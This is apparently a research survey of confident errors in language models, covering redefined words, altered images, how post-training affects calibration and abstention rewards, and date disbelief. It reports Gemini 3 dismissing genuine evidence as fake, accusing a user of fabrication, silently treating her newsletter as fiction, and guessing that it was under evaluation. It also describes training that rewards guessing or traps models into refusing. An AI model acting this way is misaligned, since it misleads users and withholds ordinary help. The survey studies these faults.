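A model can be wrong more often without being confident in its wrong answers. To test for confidence, Wu and Xiao first recorded DeepSeek V4 Flash's answer to each of 761 questions with random sampling switched off, then drew ten random samples per question. The first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of those (41%), all ten samples repeated that wrong answer, which makes them stable errors.

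| Kind of word | Questions | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer in all ten samples | Majority of samples still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 461 | 168 | 74 | 110 |
| Invented word | 158 | 40 | 12 | 23 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 142 | 21 | 7 | 9 |

Stable errors occurred on 16% of questions about redefined words, 8% about invented words and 5% about words with their usual meaning. This fits the prediction, but mostly because the model made more errors of every kind on redefined words. The share of errors that were stable was 44% for redefined words and 30% for invented words. This difference could be chance, since there were only 12 stable errors on invented words. A majority vote over the samples left 65% of the errors on redefined words uncorrected.

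On 61 of the 229 questions, the first answer was wrong but all ten samples agreed on the correct one, which is puzzling. With sampling switched off, a model should give its most likely answer, so any other answer has a probability of at most 50%, and the chance of drawing it ten times in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. The first answers and the samples therefore probably came from somewhat different prompts or settings. Without those 61 questions, 55% of the errors would be stable, and majority voting would correct only 15% of all errors instead of 38%.

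Wu and Xiao also tested whether disagreement among the samples or low stated confidence predicts DeepSeek's errors. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on the 456 questions in the first table.

| Warning signal | New meaning | Invented word | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Low stated confidence | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The second row is the best evidence for the prediction. The model's stated confidence moderately predicted its errors on invented words but did not predict its errors on redefined ones. The 95% intervals for those two figures, 0.64 to 0.79 and 0.38 to 0.55, do not overlap. The intervals for disagreement do overlap, so that difference is less certain. Wu and Xiao report no such figures for GPT-6 Astra. The test gave the models no way to decline or ask for the definition, which a well-designed assistant might do.

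Stable errors also occur on ordinary questions where nobody has redefined anything. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the wrong first answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

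Semantic entropy (the spread of meanings over sampled answers) had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The lower range is almost inevitable, since semantic entropy is equally low whether the samples agree on a wrong answer or a right one. But token probabilities did little better on the self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

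### Where the missing meaning has to come from

DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the 761 questions rose from 70% to 97% when the prompt included the source's definition. To test whether the model already knew the special meaning and only needed a reminder, Wu and Xiao named the domain, asked the model to explain each term from its own knowledge, and then gave it that explanation with the question. Accuracy rose only to 71%, because the model's explanations fixed 86 errors but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones.

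The source's definition may improve accuracy partly because the right option often shares words with it. But on 180 questions where a check found no overlap that gave away the answer, the definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it from 62% to 54%.

The GPT models are good at applying a new meaning when the prompt gives one. On 1,244 human-written questions from an earlier benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 99.8%, compared with 63.0% for a later version of DeepSeek Flash. The GPT models therefore go wrong mainly because they lack the new definition and do not detect that it is missing.

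Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. On 1,500 contract questions, adding the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. It fixed 163 of 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Faulty questions may explain some of the remaining errors. On a separate set of 671 questions built around the definitions, adding the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%.

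Wu and Xiao designed the questions to depend on the missing definitions, so these figures don't measure how often missing definitions cause trouble in ordinary work. On ContractNLI, a public test of whether statements follow from a contract, adding definitions raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

### Would a second model catch the error?

DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed about 65 of the 83 questions (78%) that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, the figure would be about 29%. Both models may have learned the same usual meanings from similar text, but the overlap could also come from errors in the answer key or from questions that are hard for some other reason. The 78% counts every question that both models got wrong, whether or not they chose the same wrong option.

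Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on ordinary questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two figures are not directly comparable, because this measure is much stricter. The second model has to give the same wrong answer every time, and the questions had no fixed options. Still, a second model seems more promising for catching mistakes specific to one model than for catching mistaken expectations that both share. For example, if an office changed hands after both models' cutoffs, their agreement on the former holder would not be evidence that this person is still in office.

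### Familiar pictures with a changed detail

Unlike the contract question, a picture of a five-legged dog includes the information that would correct the model. Tests with altered pictures can therefore show whether a familiar subject misleads a model even when the evidence is visible in the picture.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that accept images, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals and asked how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2% of the time, but scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects. The study had seven tasks, which also included logos with an extra stripe and flags with a missing star. Across all seven, the models averaged 17% on the main questions, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

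Poor image perception is an unlikely explanation. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. The five tested models are closed, so this result presumably comes from other models. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 points and roughly halved the share of familiar answers. Some pictures were also difficult for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% with limited time.

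A later study, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on easier pictures. It used 554 pairs of images, each with a normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. People chose the right count for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%.

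Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. The models gave the usual count about two thirds of the time when something was missing, such as one of four legs, compared with 22% to 36% when something was added. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture.

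Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several ways to make models rely more on the image:

| Change | Average gain in accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 3.8 points |
| Increasing the model's internal attention to the parts to count | 3.3 points |

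The last two rows cover only some of the models. The gains are small, and even with the warning, average accuracy reached only 53.8%. The main tests ran with reasoning off, so they may understate what some models can do with more time, but reasoning helped the four models tested with it only a little.

These experiments support the idea that familiarity misleads, but they don't show that the models were confident in the familiar count. Vo and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, and average accuracy varied by less than one point, but the answers to individual pictures could still have changed between runs. Neither study compares altered familiar objects with equally complex objects that the models have never seen, the visual equivalent of invented words.

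### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Similar errors occur in tasks that need no outside facts. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to decode words in which each letter had moved one place forward in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", the model correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, one per line, but then wrote the word as "infield" instead of "infidel". It began the word with the likelier token "in" instead of the correct one, "inf", and continued with "field".

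The model also had to count repeated letters and to form a word from the initials of other words. When counting, it favoured round numbers such as 20 and 30, and for most other lengths it never gave the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tried adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge", and separately fine-tuned a single layer of the network on a few thousand examples.

| | Counting letters | Decoding words | Forming words from initials |
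|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The answers in the final test never appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so the model could not have memorised them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the original model already represented the information it needed, but its prior steered it away from the right answer. As evidence, they note that fine-tuning helped less on two tasks where no answer is especially likely in ordinary text, including multiplying three-digit numbers.

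But fine-tuning can teach a model a new procedure as well as reveal one it already had. A model that learns to join the first letters of some words can do the same with other words, whether or not it had the ability before. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to read the answers from the model's internal activity, but the probes failed almost completely on answers missing from their training examples. For counting and initials, the added instruction is better evidence of unused knowledge, because it raised accuracy roughly fourfold without changing any weights. It barely helped with decoding, even though the clearest case of unused knowledge is the "infidel" example, where the model had written out every correct letter.

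The errors on altered pictures also seem to come partly from information the models had but didn't use. When Alzahrani and colleagues increased the weight models gave to parts of an image they had already received, some wrong answers became right. The errors on redefined words come mostly from missing information, because the source's definition fixed them and the model's own explanation did not.

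A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data includes a newer one. The small OLMo 2 models did this, so a better prompt or some fine-tuning might bring out the newer answers. Neither would help with a change that came after the training data ended.

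## Does post-training make confident errors more common?

Nearly all the models people use have gone through *post-training*, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward replies that score well (reinforcement learning). The usual forms of post-training seem to make confident errors more common, while some newer forms make them rarer. But most of the evidence concerns obscure facts, and very little concerns facts that have changed.

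### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace invented answers to both stages of training. For the first stage, they compare producing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a test consists half of true statements and half of random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that does badly on the test must also produce false statements:

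$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of true and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration and is small after the first stage of training.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that predicts text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. But a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors.

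Asking a model the same question several times often exposes this kind of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts. Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most tests give developers little reason to do this. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to favour the ones that guess.

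### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average score for answering is

$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is above zero when $p > c/(1+c)$.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
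| 19 | 95% |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such a threshold to the instructions of existing tests, so that a model can adjust to it. (They give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

The rule works only as well as the confidence it uses, and a model can honestly report high confidence in a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 95% sure that Francis is pope should answer, since its expected score is 0.80. If Leo XIV has since become pope, that answer scores −3. The model would decline only if the penalty were above 19. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require the model to be 99% sure before answering. That would block the outdated answer, but also every correct answer the model is 95% sure of.

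### Five families of models, before and after

OpenAI's GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens more widely, using 22,267 factual questions from the public datasets PopQA and TriviaQA. It compared five open base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions.

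Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, and a "Gate B" error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often answers at least that confident were wrong.

| Model | Gate B errors, base | Gate B errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
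|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Gate B errors increased partly because the post-trained models were more confident in general. Mistral-7B's confident right answers also rose, from 2,378 to 4,133. But the last two columns show that high confidence also became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. Most wrong answers still had confidence below 0.95, including 89% of those from the post-trained Mistral-7B.

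The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's tables give different figures. For Qwen3-8B, Gate B errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls after post-training in one table and rises in another. But every comparison of a base model with its post-trained version shows a large increase in Gate B errors, and two human annotators confirmed that 98.6% of a sample of 500 were real factual mistakes.

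Larger models may behave differently. In Qian and colleagues' test on economic facts, GPT-5 claimed to know far fewer answers than it could give.

### The chat format and the stages of training

A post-trained model normally receives each question inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Huang and colleagues removed the template to test whether it caused the extra confidence.

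| Model | Gate B errors, base | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B, so the counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of it. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to give only a name, and the prompt without a template had neither. Whether the weights or the template cause the errors matters little to users, who nearly always use the two together.

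The developers of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, published a version from every stage of its training, which allowed a more detailed comparison:

| Stage | Gate B errors | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

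The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so a change in length can't explain the trend.

The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Its loss for each pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that the linear probes used to turn a score into a probability, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred reply. The loss is 0.13 when $\beta\Delta$ is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4, and it never reaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss by pushing the two replies further apart, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the preferred reply is true.

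Huang and colleagues capped $\beta\Delta$, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain. After one pass through the training data, this reduced Mistral-7B's Gate B errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes the reduction was 35%, mainly because ordinary DPO had raised the number of errors to 2,409. The cap seems to prevent prolonged training from adding confident errors but leave most of the existing ones in place.

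### Errors that survive resampling

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. To calculate it, a program groups the answers that mean the same thing and applies the entropy formula to the groups' shares. If seven of ten answers name Francis, however they word it, two name Benedict and one names Leo, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten name Francis, it is 0.

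In Huang and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in post-trained models, which is almost the same as guessing. The lower figure is less surprising if it covers only answers with a probability above 0.95, because a model will usually repeat such answers whether they are right or wrong. In a separate test restricted to those answers, agreement across samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. The entropy of the model's final token probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, so it still gave some warning of errors.

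Huang and colleagues sampled the models ten times on each Gate B error, at a temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of the most likely tokens. Mistral-7B kept producing the same wrong name for 68.4% of its errors, and Qwen3-8B for 72.3%. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the figures fell to 44% and 50%. Many of these errors are therefore stable, but how many depends on the sampling temperature.

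Telling the model to admit uncertainty didn't help much either. On one set of questions, the instruction removed 5.6% of the confident errors but also lost 35% of the right answers. Four other methods applied after training removed at most 8.3% of the confident errors.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning need not reward guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer, and gave it the reward

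$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*. A wrong answer costs 0.90 points at 95% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The best policy is therefore to give the likeliest answer and report its true chance of being right.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs of evidence. In two thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer had been removed. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

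| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained with a right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained with the calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also halved the base model's error on other questions about trivia, science and mathematics, although the remaining 0.21 is still large. The right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration on those other questions but improved it on HotpotQA, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse.

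The reward needs to cover correctness as well as calibration, because a model rewarded only for calibration can score perfectly by giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that training on the Brier score alone came close to this, with a calibration error of 0.009 and an accuracy of 0.55%. Other rewards in the same comparison kept accuracy between 63% and 68%.

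*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the calibration reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose an answer counts only if its confidence $q$ exceeds a threshold $t$, with a right answer earning $1-t$ and a wrong one losing $t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns $q - q^2/2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2/2$. Doubling these scores gives the reward Damani and colleagues used. A model trained this way should decline appropriately at any threshold, provided its confidence is accurate on the questions users ask.

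### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a reward that treats declining as a mistake. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, without access to documents, on a set of factual questions called CRAG.

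| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reward with a neutral score for declining | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The middle row is direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument. When declining scored no better than a mistake, the model stopped declining, and most of the extra answers were wrong. With the neutral score, wrong answers fell by almost two thirds, while accuracy fell by 1.4 points. When the model was also given retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

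This kind of training can make a model refuse too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that arises when training compares several attempts at the same question. Early on, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals always score higher. Once every attempt is a refusal, the model has no difference to learn from and keeps refusing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

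In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the reward for each question according to how consistent the model's attempts were. Their method outperformed a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. They used AbstentionBench, which includes many questions a model should decline to answer, some because the information is out of date. Damani and colleagues note that in earlier tests on AbstentionBench, training models to reason often made them worse at declining.

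### Making the wording match the model

Developers can also change how a model words its answers without trying to change the answers themselves. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and added a phrase to each answer to reflect how many samples agreed with it. They marked an answer with 60% agreement as "likely" and one with more than 90% as "certain". They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the reworded answers.

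They scored how well the wording matched the agreement, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53. The fine-tuned models scored 0.71 to 0.79 with the phrases worked into the sentences. Accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter model fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the question set.

This makes it easier for a reader to spot an invented answer that changes from one sample to the next, but it would make a stable error harder to spot. If all ten samples named Francis, the training example would state that it is *certain* that Francis is pope.

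### Would any of this help with facts that have changed?

PopQA and TriviaQA mostly test how well a model recalls obscure facts. Huang and colleagues' examples of confident errors include the wrong director for *Star Wars* and the wrong author for a spy novel, and neither fact has changed. HotpotQA tests whether a model detects missing evidence, which it can often do from the paragraphs it is given. CRAG includes facts that change over time, but Wei and colleagues' main results don't separate them from the rest.

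Wu and Xiao's experiment with redefined words suggests that success on obscure facts may not carry over. The stated confidence of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a post-trained model, gave some warning of errors on invented words but none on familiar words with new meanings. Wu and Xiao didn't test the model's base version, so post-training may not be the cause.

Post-training could plausibly make outdated answers more confident. Base models tend to be less confident about facts that can change than about fixed ones, and training that sharpens all of a model's probabilities would hide some of that uncertainty. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the game with the key and the hammer, where the model's choices stopped matching the odds that the rule had changed. The next section describes how fine-tuning can also affect what a model accepts about the present date.

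Rewarding a model for calibration or for declining to answer could reduce confident errors about facts that have changed, if the answer key is newer than the model's training text. Outdated answers would then lose points, and the model could learn to be less confident about the kinds of fact that change often. It still couldn't tell which facts had changed, so it would have to hedge or withhold many answers that were still correct.

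The right amount of doubt would also keep growing after training. For the offices that change hands every two years on average, 78% of the old names are still correct six months after a model's cutoff. If developers train the model with an answer key from that date, a well-calibrated model would answer even with a penalty of 3 points per mistake. A year later, only 47% of the names are correct, and a model that was still 78% confident would keep answering and lose about 1.1 points per question on average.

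## Why do some models reject evidence that the world has moved on?

Some models reject news from after their training cutoff, even when a user or search engine supplies it. A model shows *date disbelief* when it refuses to accept that the present is later than its training data suggests. The best-known example is Google's Gemini 3.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a round-up of early reactions, includes an account by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access. He could not persuade the model that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them all fake and accused him of making them with AI. It argued that genuine Wikipedia entries were machine-written and cited tiny details in image-search thumbnails as proof. Karpathy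 then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right. He suspected that he had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so his experience may not be typical.

But a correct date in the system prompt did not solve the problem. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work when its prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, which Google shows to users in summarised form, the model placed the real world in 2023 or 2024 and treated the newsletter as fiction. It then returned the edits without mentioning this. Blair also reports that Gemini often said it was at least 99% likely to be in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at anywhere from 10% to 65%.

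Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, found the same pattern in February 2026 with search switched on. When he asked who leads the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it compared the search results to satire or an alternate reality because they carried 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. On a question about the best current language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation, although both existed. On another about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House, the model reasoned that the search results were almost certainly simulated. The date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, should have corrected the model, but it took the date as further evidence of a test.

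Kaufman adds that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it took a lot of time and text to get there. It also didn't apply the same doubt to its own knowledge. Of the questions Gemini 3 Pro failed to get right on a factual test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, it answered 88% incorrectly and declined the rest. For GPT-5.1, the share answered incorrectly was 51%.

An older model behaved similarly. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes how the model blamed a date in 2025 on a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised for its error, then wrote that April 2025 was about a year away.

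### Three explanations for one news article

A model can reject good evidence without breaking Bayes' rule. Suppose it considers three explanations: the year is still 2024, the year is 2026, or the conversation is a test or fiction set in 2026. It then reads a news article dated 2026, which would hardly ever turn up in 2024 but is equally likely under the other two explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the article | Prior × probability | Posterior |
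|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still 2024 | 94% | 0.0001 | 0.000094 | 0.3% |
| Really 2026 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 16.6% |
| Test or fiction | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 83.1% |

The article all but rules out 2024. Most of the probability moves to the test, because a test was five times as probable as 2026 beforehand and the article doesn't change that ratio. Each further article of the same kind multiplies both products by 0.5, so the probability of 2026 approaches one in six but never exceeds it.

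This learner follows Cromwell's rule, since none of its priors is zero, and it has completely revised its belief about 2024. To assign a high probability to 2026, it needs evidence that a test could not easily produce. For example, the model might choose its own search queries and find thousands of unrelated websites that agree on small details. If this result has a probability of 0.5 in the real 2026 and 0.01 in a test, the odds for 2026 rise from 1:5 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

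That may be why a web search convinced Karpathy's model when his articles and images had not. One user can fake a few documents much more easily than the whole web. But search only helps if the model thinks a simulated web would be hard to build. In Kaufman's examples, the model attributed the search results to the simulation, so they were no more convincing than another article from the user.

In principle, small differences could add up. If each article were 1.25 times as likely to appear in the real 2026 as in a test, eight independent articles would make the real 2026 more likely than a test. But someone who sets a test in 2026 will date everything in it to match, so further articles add little evidence, like extra copies of one news agency report.

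The numbers in the table are invented, but ordinary training text could plausibly teach a model something similar. In that text, nearly every passage about events after the cutoff is a forecast, a story or a mistake, because the text was written before those events happened. A model that treats later dates as a sign of fiction will therefore be right throughout this stage of training, but it will make mistakes as soon as people start to use it, because real documents will then have those dates.

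The 94% prior on 2024 is harder to defend. Developers release models months after the cutoff, and people go on using them for a year or more, so the public almost never uses a model while its training data is still current. A model that allowed for this might start with 50% for 2024, 45% for 2026 and the same 5% for a test. One article would then raise the probability of 2026 to 90%, with no change to the evidence or to how the model updates on it.

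The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a related problem in people in 2021 and called it a *trapped prior*. Someone with a severe fear of dogs may find even a friendly dog frightening, because the fear distorts their perception, and the meeting then confirms the fear. The learner in the table is different, since it reads the article accurately and better evidence would change its conclusion. Karpathy's model may be closer to Alexander's description, because it found signs of forgery in genuine pictures and so counted evidence against its view as support.

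### Where the disbelief comes from

Every language model has a training cutoff, but only some models reject evidence that the current date is later. The best evidence on the cause is *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), an informal report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team measured date disbelief with 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. An automated grader counted how often the model's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

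The researchers started from a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts taken at random from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show date disbelief. They ran this training four times with the same prompts and changed only the source of the example answers:

- When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model doubted the date, as the standard Gemini 3 Flash does.
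- With the original Olmo answers, which two other models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1) had written, the disbelief did not persist.
- Answers by Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, two Chinese models, gave much the same result as the Olmo answers.

All four runs began with the same weights, so they had the same knowledge and training cutoff. An old cutoff alone therefore can't explain why only the answers from Gemini produced disbelief. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a similar case, which the programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2025. Google's image model Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

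The DeepMind team then mixed answers from Gemini with the Olmo answers at random. Date disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share, so it did not depend on a handful of unusual examples. The team also looked for a type of example that mattered more than others. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the answer from Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and the researchers treated these prompts separately:

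| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo | No, almost unchanged |

The 734 answers from Gemini were enough to transfer the disbelief, and replacing them with Olmo answers prevented it. Deleting them without replacing them hardly helped, so developers may not be able to remove an unwanted behavior just by removing the examples that show it.

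A likely reason is that the swap supplies hundreds of examples in which an assistant treats a date normally. Deletion adds no such examples, so the model being trained has to generalise from the other 9,266 answers, all written by a model prone to date disbelief. The DeepMind team can't tell how those answers pass on the disbelief. The answers may contain mild versions that the grader missed, or they may lead the model to take on Gemini's general character, which includes date disbelief.

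The results make two other explanations unlikely. One is that Gemini Flash acquired a fixed disbelief while learning to predict text, but changing the fine-tuning answers removed the disbelief. The other is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data. This is known to occur between models that have the same starting weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share them.

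The team tried the same swaps on prompts whose answers contained refusals or role-play, and on 2,327 prompts where an answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these swaps changed date disbelief more than expected from the number of answers swapped. This is weak evidence that the disbelief doesn't come from a general suspicion of tests. In terms of the three explanations, training on Gemini's answers may increase disbelief mainly by making a late date seem impossible, and less by raising the 5% prior on a test. But an automated grader chose these prompts and may have mislabeled some, since nearly a quarter of all answers seems like too many to mention simulations.

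Blair guessed that Google had given Gemini too much reinforcement learning on test-like tasks. A companion post by Google DeepMind makes it less likely that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour directly. The team compared the released versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Both behaved similarly on a range of safety tests, including in how often they recognised that they were being tested. Reinforcement learning could still be the original source, since the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers may have picked up the behaviour that way.

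### How fine-tuning fixes the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments with OLMo 2 suggest why fine-tuning has so much influence here. Before fine-tuning, the two models gave an average probability of only about 6% to the year they named as the current one. After fine-tuning, the average was 60% for one model and 53% for the other. A model that has only learned to predict text therefore has little confidence in its answer for contrary evidence to overcome, while a fine-tuned assistant has much more.

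The years in the fine-tuning examples largely determine which year a model gives as the current one. When the researchers shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the models named the year that the shifted examples implied, and one gave 2223. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model still named a single year, 2021, but with a probability of only 19%.

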